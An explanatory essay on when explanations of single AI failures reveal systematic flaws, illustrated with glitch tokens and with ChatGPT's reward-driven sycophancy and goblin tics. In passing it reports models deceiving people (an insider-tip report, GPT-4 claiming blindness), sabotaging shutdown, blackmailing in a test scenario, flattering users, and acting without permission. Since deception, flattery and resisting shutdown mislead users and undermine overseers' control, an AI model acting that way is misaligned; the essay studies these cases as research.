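# When explanations of individual AI failures reveal a systematic flaw and when they remain anecdotes

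## What it takes for explanations of single failures to add up

Error analysis is the study of an AI system's mistakes and their causes. Developers use it to decide what to repair and whether to release a system, while regulators and outside researchers use it to judge how far to trust one. It usually starts with a single case, such as a wrong answer or a crash, which somebody examines until they can explain it. Sometimes many such explanations together reveal a lasting defect, as happened with "glitch tokens", odd scraps of text that make language models misbehave. In other cases, investigators explain one incident and a similar one follows anyway, as with Waymo's driverless cars and stopped school buses.

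One January morning, a car with a camera and software for recognising stop signs drives straight past one. This is a *failure*, a single output or action of a system that is wrong, harmful or unwanted. The owner looks up the photo, sees snow over half the sign, and concludes that the snow hid it. This *case explanation*, an account of why one particular failure happened, may well be right. But the owner probably wants to know whether the car is bad at stop signs in snow. That would be a *systematic flaw*, a lasting property of a system that makes it fail more often on a describable kind of input or situation. Until somebody shows that the snow explanation holds beyond that one morning, it is an *anecdote*, even if it is true of that case.

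One confirmed anecdote is enough to refute the claim that something never happens. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment in which a language model managing a stock portfolio received an insider tip and then sometimes gave its manager a deceptive report. The experimenters called their single example an "existence proof" and declined to estimate how likely the behaviour was. The call for contributions to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of stories about AI systems that surprised their makers, goes further and claims that the stories teach "how the unexpected is routine". That is a claim about frequency, but a call for surprising stories leaves out the unsurprising cases needed to judge how often surprises occur.

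Anecdotes also lose their context as people retell them. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely told the worker it was blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Outsiders cannot check what other hints the model received because OpenAI did not publish the *transcript*, the full record of the run with its inputs, written reasoning, actions and results.

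### Errors without a denominator

Suppose an engineer tests the car's software on 1,000 photos of stop signs, and it misses 100. The engineer looks through the misses and finds snow in 40 of them. This seems to show that snow accounts for 40% of the errors, and it would probably be enough to get a project on snow funded.

The trouble is that 40% is a share of the errors, and a systematic flaw concerns a different fraction. The *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by all the occasions on which the failure could have happened. The count of those occasions is the *denominator*. For snow, it is the number of snowy photos in the whole set, and no amount of staring at the 100 misses will reveal it. The same misses fit very different situations:

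| Snowy photos among the 1,000 | Failure rate in snow | Failure rate in the other photos |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 of 400 = 10% | 60 of 600 = 10% |
| 80 | 40 of 80 = 50% | 60 of 920 = 6.5% |
| 800 | 40 of 800 = 5% | 60 of 200 = 30% |

If the test set has 400 snowy photos, the software does as badly in snow as everywhere else, and the 40% only reflects that the photos came from a snowy place. If it has 80, the software misses half the signs in snow, and the engineer has found a serious problem. If it has 800, the software does better in snow than elsewhere.

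Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

P(miss | snow) = P(snow | miss) × P(miss) / P(snow)

Looking only at errors gives the first factor on the right. With 80 snowy photos, the full calculation is 0.40 × 0.10 / 0.08 = 0.50. The enrichment ratio is the share of snow among the misses divided by the share of snow among all photos. It is 1 when 400 photos are snowy, 5 when 80 are, and 0.5 when 800 are. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), a study of what four language models know about the world's writing systems, uses this ratio. Out of 3,000 questions, the study found 172 on which all four models gave the same wrong answer. It then compared each feature's share of those errors with its share of the questions that had a checkable answer.

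Researchers often skip this step. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) surveyed ten papers that sorted a language system's errors by hand. The papers examined between 50 and 200 errors each, frequently less than 5% of the total. Wu and colleagues warn that ignoring the successes can lead researchers to prioritise groups of inputs that the system handles well on average. They also ask for exact definitions, such as "longer than 20 tokens" instead of "long" (a token is a word or a piece of one). A *slice*, which is a describable subset of inputs such as stop signs in snow, needs the same precision. An engineer who decides what counts as "snowy" while looking at the misses will include a missed sign with a few flakes on it but leave out a recognised sign with just as many.

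Summerfield and colleagues recall how research on teaching apes language went wrong in roughly this way in the 1960s and 1970s. The chimpanzee Washoe, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", and the observation became famous. But the researchers hadn't counted the combinations that meant nothing, so they didn't know how often an apt one would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. The full record showed that trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see, and funding for the research collapsed.

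### One run is one draw

A language model can give different answers to the same question. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, gave three different dates, all wrong. Explaining why the model said "15 June" would only explain a random draw. Its tendency to give a confident date at all seems more likely to be a systematic flaw.

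Operators can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, and at temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely token. Runs still differ, because of rounding in the hardware and the way servers batch requests. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect of randomness on *agents*, language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. They collected 60,000 runs on 500 software repairs. Averaged over the tasks, one agent had a 52.9% chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts but only a 15.5% chance of solving it all five times. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text. A careful reader of one failed transcript may find the step where things went wrong, but the next run may not include that step.

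One failure in one run is compatible with any failure rate from 2.5% to 100%, at the 95% confidence level. The standard textbook formula does not work for such a small test. It puts the margin of error at 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), which is zero for one failure in one run (p = 1, n = 1), as if the system were certain to fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, describe better methods for small tests, including the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval, which gives the range above. It includes every failure rate under which the observed result would not be too surprising, with a cut-off of 2.5% on each side for a 95% interval. A system with a failure rate of 1%, for example, fails in a single run only 1% of the time, so the interval excludes that rate. It also excludes every other rate below 2.5%, but no high rates.

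Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than it needs to be and prefer two alternatives. For a single failure, their lower bounds are about 16% and 21% instead of 2.5%, but their upper bounds are still at or near 100%. A more serious problem is that all three methods assume nobody picked the run because it failed, and most case explanations start with a run picked for that reason. If a thousand people try a prompt and the one who gets a shocking reply posts it, the data are one failure in a thousand, and the exact interval runs from 0.0025% to about 0.56%.

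The obvious remedy is *resampling*, which means running the model again from the same point many times to see how often it does the same thing. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one model five times on 32 test points. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. A single run would have shown some of those 16 as failures, indistinguishable from the one that failed every time.

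However, a few repeat runs establish less than people tend to assume. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another, while a different model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. The paper says the three low scores suggest a "deterministic failure mode". But at the 95% confidence level, three failures in three runs exclude only failure rates below 29%. Ten failures in ten runs would exclude rates below 69%.

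### One symptom, several causes

A failure that recurs reliably can still have several causes. The 40 snowy misses might include some signs covered by snow and others in plain view that blend into a white background. A tally of "snow errors" would count both kinds together, but clearing the signs would fix only the first. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when a language model seems to deceive or resist control, the behaviour can come from an attempt to follow ambiguous instructions, from role-play, from a habit, rewarded in training, of finishing the task, or from a genuine internal goal. They cite a report that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, which the experimenters linked to self-preservation. Follow-up work traced much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and the incentive to complete the task.

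A model's written reasoning often includes a stated motive, but that motive may have little effect on what the model does. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested one such motive by resampling, using a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee over an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail and reran the model 100 times from each sentence of the reasoning. When they resampled sentences that put the model's survival first until that idea had disappeared from the reasoning, the mix of outcomes barely changed. Removing sentences that laid out a plan changed it more. Most readers of such a transcript would conclude that the model blackmailed the employee to save itself, but these results give that explanation little support. The method can only test motives that appear in the text.

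One cause can also produce several symptoms. A fogged lens can make a car miss stop signs, misread speed limits and lose the lane markings, and three teams may investigate these failures separately. In language models, the symptoms can seem unrelated to the cause. Gupta and colleagues gave a small model extra training on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences. In a standard test for broader misbehaviour, 5.88% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Someone explaining those answers one at a time would have little reason to suspect the training on aesthetic preferences.

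For this reason, a *failure mode*, a named kind of failure that groups many single failures by what they look like, is not yet a cause. Not every failure has a *root cause*, the earliest cause whose removal would have prevented it. If the software misses a sign only when snow and dusk coincide, removing either one would have prevented the failure.

### Four tests

Whether case explanations add up to knowledge of a flaw depends on how they fare in four tests.

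One test of an explanation is whether it holds on new examples that nobody used to form it. An engineer who looks for patterns in 100 misses will find some. If twenty features have no effect, and each independently has a 5% chance of looking important by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Checking the pattern on a second batch of photos, with a feature such as "snowy" defined beforehand, rules out most of these accidents.

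**Comparison with successes.** A supposed cause should be more common among failures than among successes. If 80 photos are snowy, snow appears in 40% of the misses and 4.4% of the recognised signs. If 400 are snowy, it appears in 40% of both. This comparison is impossible without knowing how many photos are snowy overall. A higher rate among the misses shows only an association, because snow often comes with dim light and dirty lenses, which could also cause misses.

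An **intervention** tests whether changing the supposed cause, with everything else held fixed, changes the failure rate. The engineer could edit the snow out of the 80 photos. If the failure rate drops from 50% to around 6.5%, snow was responsible. If it stays near 50%, the dim light is the more likely cause.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran many experiments of this kind on language models. In one, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short random-number function whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, for instance 2 to 9, which is what the names suggest. After the investigators renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. This is strong evidence that the names misled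 the model on this function. Finding out how often misleading names cause errors in all the code people show the model would require counting those errors against a total number of cases. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations from such experiments to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, and they score predictions only against the measured changes in behaviour.

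A failed intervention can also mislead, because the result may mostly reflect a clumsy edit. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that inserting handwritten sentences into a model's reasoning had little effect, while replacements that the model itself might have produced had much larger effects. Similarly, if painting out the snow leaves a grey smear across the sign, the software may still miss the sign because of the smear.

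An explanation should let someone predict new failures, including in conditions unlike those already seen. Held-out data can't fully test this, because the new photos are of the same kind as the old ones. Suppose the engineer thinks that snow causes failures by breaking up the stop sign's eight-sided outline. Then white stickers along the sign's edge should cause failures even in July, and snow on the ground should make no difference. Nobody has tested either prediction, and either could turn out wrong, whereas an explanation that fits any result would give the engineer nothing to test.

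Not every claim needs all four. Gupta and colleagues propose that the evidence should match the claim, so a claim about what a system does needs different support from a claim about the mechanism behind it. A carmaker that only wants to warn drivers about snowy junctions can rely on the comparison with successes, repeated on held-out photos. A carmaker that plans to retrain the software on thousands of snowy pictures also needs the intervention, because pictures of snow at noon will not help if the real cause was dim light.

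## Glitch tokens: one cause that predicts new failures

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that OpenAI's models could not repeat certain strings of text. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". An older model, GPT-3 davinci-instruct-beta, answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." By May 2024, other researchers could identify many of a model's failing strings before prompting it.

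### How a string gets its own token

Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with a number, so the model receives numbers rather than letters. Most developers build the tokenizer by byte-pair encoding, which starts from the single characters (strictly, the bytes) in a sample of text. It finds the most common adjacent pair, makes it a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. If "snow" is common in the sample, the procedure might join "o" and "w", then "n" and "ow", then "s" and "now". The vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3 has 50,257 tokens.

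For each token, the model stores a list of numbers called an input embedding, and all later computation starts from there. The numbers are random at first. As the model learns to predict text, training gradually adjusts them, but it adjusts a token's embedding only when that token occurs in the training text.

Glitch tokens come from building the tokenizer and training the model on different text. A string can be common in the tokenizer's text and nearly absent from the model's. Willison (2023), a software developer, noted that GPT-4 treated "davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The token may come from a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. Sometimes a single file is enough to produce such tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used StarCoder2's public tokenizer data to trace several Swiss German tokens to one list of Wordle solutions.

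Other tokens are leftovers from the merging. "Practitioner" and "practitioners" have their own tokens, so the token "practition" rarely appears. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, a post that checked GPT-2's tokens against a recreation of its training data, found "practition" in 13 of 20,610 files, mostly in misspellings and broken lines.

### From odd clusters to 133 strings

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found the glitch tokens by accident, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They were sorting embeddings into clusters and checking which token lay nearest the centre of each, and the same few out-of-place strings kept turning up. In GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's vocabulary, these strings lay close to the average of all the embeddings. They learned little from a web search, so they asked ChatGPT about the strings and got the strange replies.

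Then they tested the whole vocabulary by asking davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and removed the ones it repeated correctly. They gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which narrowed them to 374. They judged 241 of these "merely confused", such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". The other 133, about 0.26% of the vocabulary, were "truly weird".

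A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), added a comparison group. Three models saw a few examples of a string followed by its copy and then had to copy a new one:

| Model | Odd tokens copied | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

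The last column is the most useful. The models didn't fail on random letters and digits, so the strangeness of "SolidGoldMagikarp" doesn't explain why they failed on it. A tokenizer splits a random string into short pieces that are common in the model's training data, but it keeps each of the odd strings as a single piece that rarely or never appeared there.

Rumbelow and Watkins offered this as a "possible, partial explanation". Many of the strings appeared to come from online shops, game logs and Reddit, sources that OpenAI may have left out of the training text. A third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, traced the origins of individual strings. They said this explained how the strings had got into the vocabulary, not why they glitched.

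### Finding the tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo, of the AI company Cohere, turned the idea into a search that works on any open model with a byte-pair tokenizer. They first remove tokens they cannot test properly, such as fragments of a single character and tokens the tokenizer never produces from real text.

Next they score every remaining token by how untrained it looks, without running the model. Most models have separate input and output embeddings. For these models, the score is the length of the token's input embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). Developers commonly use weight decay, which pulls these numbers slightly towards zero at each training step. An embedding that training doesn't otherwise update shrinks or stays at its low starting length.

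Some models use one embedding for both purposes, and there the length is less informative. Training affects the outgoing embedding of every token at every step, because the model must also learn which tokens *not* to predict. Tokens that are never the right answer all move in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo therefore take some tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders, and average their embeddings to get a reference *u*. The score of a token with embedding *e* is its cosine distance from the reference:

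distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near 0 means that the token points the same way as the unused ones.

The last step is to test the most suspicious 2% of tokens on the model. Land and Bartolo wrote three prompts designed to make the model almost certain to output the token next. One describes a device that repeats its input exactly, gives a long run of identical examples, and stops where the token should appear again. If the model gives the token a probability below 1% on all three prompts, they count the token as confirmed.

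They did this for 24 models and found confirmed tokens in every one. Usually 5–50% of the candidates failed, which amounted to 0.1–1% of the whole vocabulary. But only 6 of 1,280 candidates failed in Jamba, while 2,450 of 2,966 failed in Qwen1.5 32B, whose developers had extended a large tokenizer taken from elsewhere.

### How the explanation does on the four tests

The scores come from the weights alone, so each confirmed token is an example that was not used to form the hypothesis. Most of the 24 models also came out after Rumbelow and Watkins published their hypothesis.

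Testing only the most suspicious 2% of tokens could miss failures among the other 98%, and it can't show whether those tokens fail less often. Land and Bartolo tested all 49,575 tokens for one model, OLMo. Of the 191 that failed, 175 were among the 993 most suspicious, so the failure rate was 17.6% for the suspicious tokens and about 0.03% for the rest. OLMo's training text is public, so they could also count how often each token occurs in it, and the suspicion scores closely followed those counts.

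Rarity does not explain every glitch token. The string ".[" behaves as a glitch token in GPT-2, yet *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* found it in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, mostly in Wikipedia references. The post suggests that a token's behavior depends on how much it helps predict the text after it. That may be right, but it is a second explanation for the exceptions, and much less evidence supports it than supports rarity.

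The ideal intervention would train two copies of a model, one of them on extra text containing the rare strings. Comparing two existing models comes fairly close. GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo share a tokenizer built from GPT-NeoX's training text. Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 bad tokens in GPT-NeoX and over 170 in OLMo, which was trained on different text. The models also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

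In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) replaced glitch tokens with several ordinary tokens that spell exactly the same characters. One of their models correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library, but mistakes "fortawesome", which is a single token, for a game about building forts. Across ten models, the replacements repaired 85% of the failing tokens on average. The figure is this high largely because they tried up to eight replacements for each token and kept the best. Simply undoing the last merge repaired only 38–44% in the three models where they tried it.

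Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) developed another repair in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. It keeps the token but blends its embedding with those of normal tokens nearby, and it fixed 58% on the same ten models. This tests the supposed cause more directly because it changes the embedding itself. Both results indicate that the fault is in the token rather than the text. Neither shows that a lack of training examples caused the fault, and the counts from OLMo are still the best evidence for that link.

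The explanation also predicted failures in models whose weights are secret. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, so Land and Bartolo took tokens that had failed in open models with the same tokenizer and tried them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. For Anthropic's Claude 2.1 they had only a tokenizer, so they looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones, which are likely leftovers of merging. Claude 2.1 mishandled some of these too. None of them caused failures in Claude 3, which appears to have a different tokenizer that should make the old list useless.

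### Newer models, and a look-alike

The problem persisted in models released after 2023. Willison, in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, relayed a 2025 finding that DeepSeek's models read the token "Nameeee" sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and got a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

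Finke had found the word by examining GPT-oss, an open model with the same tokenizer. Many of the Chinese gambling and pornography phrases in that vocabulary have unusually long embeddings, and GPT-5 could not translate a good number of them. The 2024 method would have missed these phrases because it searches for short embeddings. Finke could not explain why weight decay had not shrunk the embeddings, and a reader objected that several influences affect an embedding's length. Researchers may need to rebuild the score for each family of models, even if the cause is the same.

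Tang and colleagues report much higher rates than Land and Bartolo did, between 11.9% and 19.5% of the vocabulary in models that include Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Most of the difference probably comes from the definition. Tang and colleagues count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Repetition failures alone make up 7–10% of the vocabulary, but even that test is looser than Land and Bartolo's. It requires only one wrong copy, while their 2024 test required the model to give the token under 1% probability after a series of examples. The two sets of figures therefore can't show whether the problem has grown. The looser test may also include tokens that fail for reasons unrelated to training.

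Tang and colleagues list Claude Opus 5 among the current models with glitch tokens, citing Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026). But Hruss describes a different problem, in which the message "see the below", followed by a dash, made Claude produce long, unrelated text. Hruss suspected that the model was filling in what looked like an unfinished prompt.

In July 2026, *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, tested a closely related behaviour with more than 1,300 requests. Three plain dashes, which are a divider in a common text format, often produced an entire essay or short story when sent with no other instructions. Two dashes, which are not a divider, got a sensible reply. When the message was the unfinished opening of a document, some answers continued from its last word. Without instructions, 7 to 10 of every 12 requests produced a document, but none of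 24 did with an added line telling Claude that it was chatting with a user.

That line didn't change the dashes or their embeddings, so barely trained tokens are a poor explanation for the failure. Someone who blamed glitch tokens because a short string had triggered a bizarre answer would have chosen the wrong fix.

### Which strings fail, and what comes out

The explanation predicts this class of failures well but helps very little in predicting any particular answer. When Rumbelow and Watkins first asked ChatGPT to repeat "Smartstocks", it reliably output "Followers". A couple of weeks later it output "406", and after that it stopped at the opening quotation mark. The failure was predictable throughout, but nobody could have worked out "406" from the token's rarity.

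Other strings gave different answers on the same day. Davinci-instruct-beta answered "guiActiveUn" with "You are not a robot" about as often as with "You are a banana", even at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations were almost equally likely, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model produced. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a later detection method, is consistent with this, since predictions across several models were more spread out after glitch tokens than after normal ones. This helps explain why the answers vary, but explaining why one of them was "You are a banana" would require tracing the circuit, the small set of internal parts, that produced it.

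Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of many thousands of answers from davinci-instruct-beta contained the string "newcom", so the answers were not simply random. The model could repeat "newcom" without difficulty. GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no sign of this pattern. The researchers suspected that it had something to do with the position of "newcom" among GPT-3's embeddings, but they could not check because OpenAI had not released them.

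## Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT: odd habits traced to training rewards

Glitch tokens cause errors because a model barely saw them in training. OpenAI traced two other problems in ChatGPT to the scores its answers received during training. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and from late 2025 its answers mentioned goblins more and more often.

A chat model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each source of scores is called a reward signal. Training also makes any trait that tends to appear in high-scoring answers more common, whether or not it was wanted.

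### An update that flattered

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday, 25 April 2025. Users complained almost at once. When one of them jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). This behaviour is usually called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as well as flattery. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o.

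OpenAI's explanation changed within days. The company first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term user feedback. Its longer account of 2 May describes a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They were meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

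An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training uses a weighted average of the two signals. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.77 to 0.63. At 30% it is still ahead, by 0.71 to 0.69, but at 50% the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. Starting from 10%, two changes that each moved 20 percentage points of weight to the thumbs signal would therefore look harmless when tested separately, but together they would put the flattering answer ahead.

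OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the published evidence for it is thin. The rollback removed all of the update's changes at once, so it could show at most that something in the update was responsible. To find out which change was responsible, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with one change left out at a time and count the flattering answers from each version. It reports no such experiment, and its release process had no sycophancy test that it could have used to count them.

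Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored in the rollback, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company kept the March version because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Altman and other leaders had also begun to receive emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

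A reward signal first added in April can't explain flattery in March. Earlier updates may have relied on user feedback in some other way, since OpenAI's first account describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of its training. In that case, the new signal made an existing tendency worse.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases were ample reason to investigate, but without knowing how many people used ChatGPT, we can't tell from them whether the April update made such crises more frequent.

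### Good figures and uneasy testers

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good. OpenAI then A/B tested several candidate versions, letting a small number of users try them and looking at their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of HH, the version that became the April update, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

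None of the offline evaluations for release measured sycophancy. The A/B test had a worse flaw because it measured user approval, and training on approval was the suspected cause of the sycophancy. If people like flattery, a model that learned to flatter from thumbs ratings will also do well in a test that counts thumbs ratings. A larger test would have given a more precise result with the same bias.

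There is good evidence that people like flattery. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises three experiments with 2,405 participants that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science*. Participants preferred assistants that validated them and trusted those assistants more, even though the validating advice made them less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict.

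The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some worried more about tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But the complaint that HH validated users too much is easier for a manager to check than a vague sense that something is off. Someone could have given the old and new versions the same hundred bad business plans and counted how many each one praised.

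OpenAI launched the update anyway, because the users who had tried it liked it and the objections were subjective. It later said the decision was "the wrong call".

The testers had some advantages over the figures. They knew earlier versions well enough to compare, and they could notice things nobody had thought to measure. They also needed few conversations to notice a common habit. A tester who holds 20 conversations has a 99.7% chance of meeting a habit that appears in a quarter of all conversations, but only an 18% chance of meeting one that appears in 1%, so a tester's good impression is weak evidence that rare failures are absent.

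OpenAI concluded that it should give such checks more weight. That may be wise, but the lesson rests largely on one case. The company has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about an update that then caused no trouble. People used to one tone may well dislike a new one, and if the testers objected to nearly every version, their objection to HH carried little information. GPT-4o had received only five major updates by then, so even a complete record would have been short.

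OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a release because of the model's behaviour. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company will now stop a launch for such reasons, but it is harder to tell whether it would do so on its testers' impressions alone if the figures were good.

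### From a few goblins to one reward

Almost any habit of a model trained this way could be blamed on its rewards. That explanation is worth little until someone identifies the specific reward and checks what it favours, as OpenAI did for the goblins.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Such complaints can have several causes at once, as those about Anthropic's Claude did. OpenAI began by checking for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

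This count showed that a few anecdotes were part of a trend, but a percentage rise doesn't give a failure rate. A 175% rise could be from 4 to 11 answers per million or from 4 to 11 per thousand. The count also includes goblins that belong in the answer, such as those in a reply about folklore. In their review of verbal tics, Wu and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of answers that contain an expression and the share of those in which it is out of place. When OpenAI later searched for other creatures, it classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

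With GPT-5.4 the goblins multiplied again, and this time the company broke the mentions down by personality. ChatGPT let users choose among several, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all "goblin" mentions. Comparing mentions per response gives:

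Nerdy versus the rest = (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

On average, a Nerdy response thus had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response. The actual rates are unknown, but this ratio limits them. If no response contained more than one mention, at most one in 78 other responses mentioned a goblin, even if every Nerdy response did. Under that assumption, someone who tried to reproduce the habit by asking ten ordinary questions without the Nerdy prompt would see no goblins at least 88% of the time.

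The ratio doesn't prove that the prompt was responsible, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. That could explain some of the gap, but to explain all of it they would have to talk about these games dozens of times as often, which is hard to believe. Sending the same questions with and without the Nerdy prompt would show how much of the gap the prompt caused.

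OpenAI already suspected its personality training, because the habit had grown from one release to the next. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning, matching those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

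If the reward had not favoured or penalised creatures, the figure should have been around 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring creatures in 16 of them. If the datasets were independent, chance alone would produce 16 or more out of 21 about 1.3% of the time. A chance result would be more likely if this reward had been picked as the most lopsided of many, but personality training was already under suspicion before the reward was examined. With more than 21 datasets, chance would also be a much less likely explanation. The preference is probably real, although its size is unknown.

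It is less clear whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" or the jokey style around it. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answers and scoring them again. The distinction hardly affects how the habit grew, since training reinforces the whole of a high-scoring answer, including words that merely appeared alongside the jokes, but it matters for the repair. If the reward favours whimsy in general, the model could start mentioning another creature once the goblins are removed, and the raccoons and pigeons suggest that this is a real risk.

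### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions came from elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked goblins and gremlins over the course of training, both with the prompt and without it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. (The levels could still be far apart: a rise from 1% to 10% of Nerdy answers would match a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% of the others.)

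OpenAI concluded that the tic had transferred and described a feedback loop. Rewarded answers contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Some of the model's answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitation, and the model can pick up the tic from these examples without any reward. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

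This evidence is correlational. Goblin mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt could have risen together because of something else in the training, such as a batch of examples that affected both. A proper test would train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they receive the Nerdy reward, then count goblin mentions without the Nerdy prompt. A third copy could receive the reward but have creature words filtered out of its training examples, which would show how much of the spread depends on the loop. These runs would be expensive at full size, and OpenAI reports none of them.

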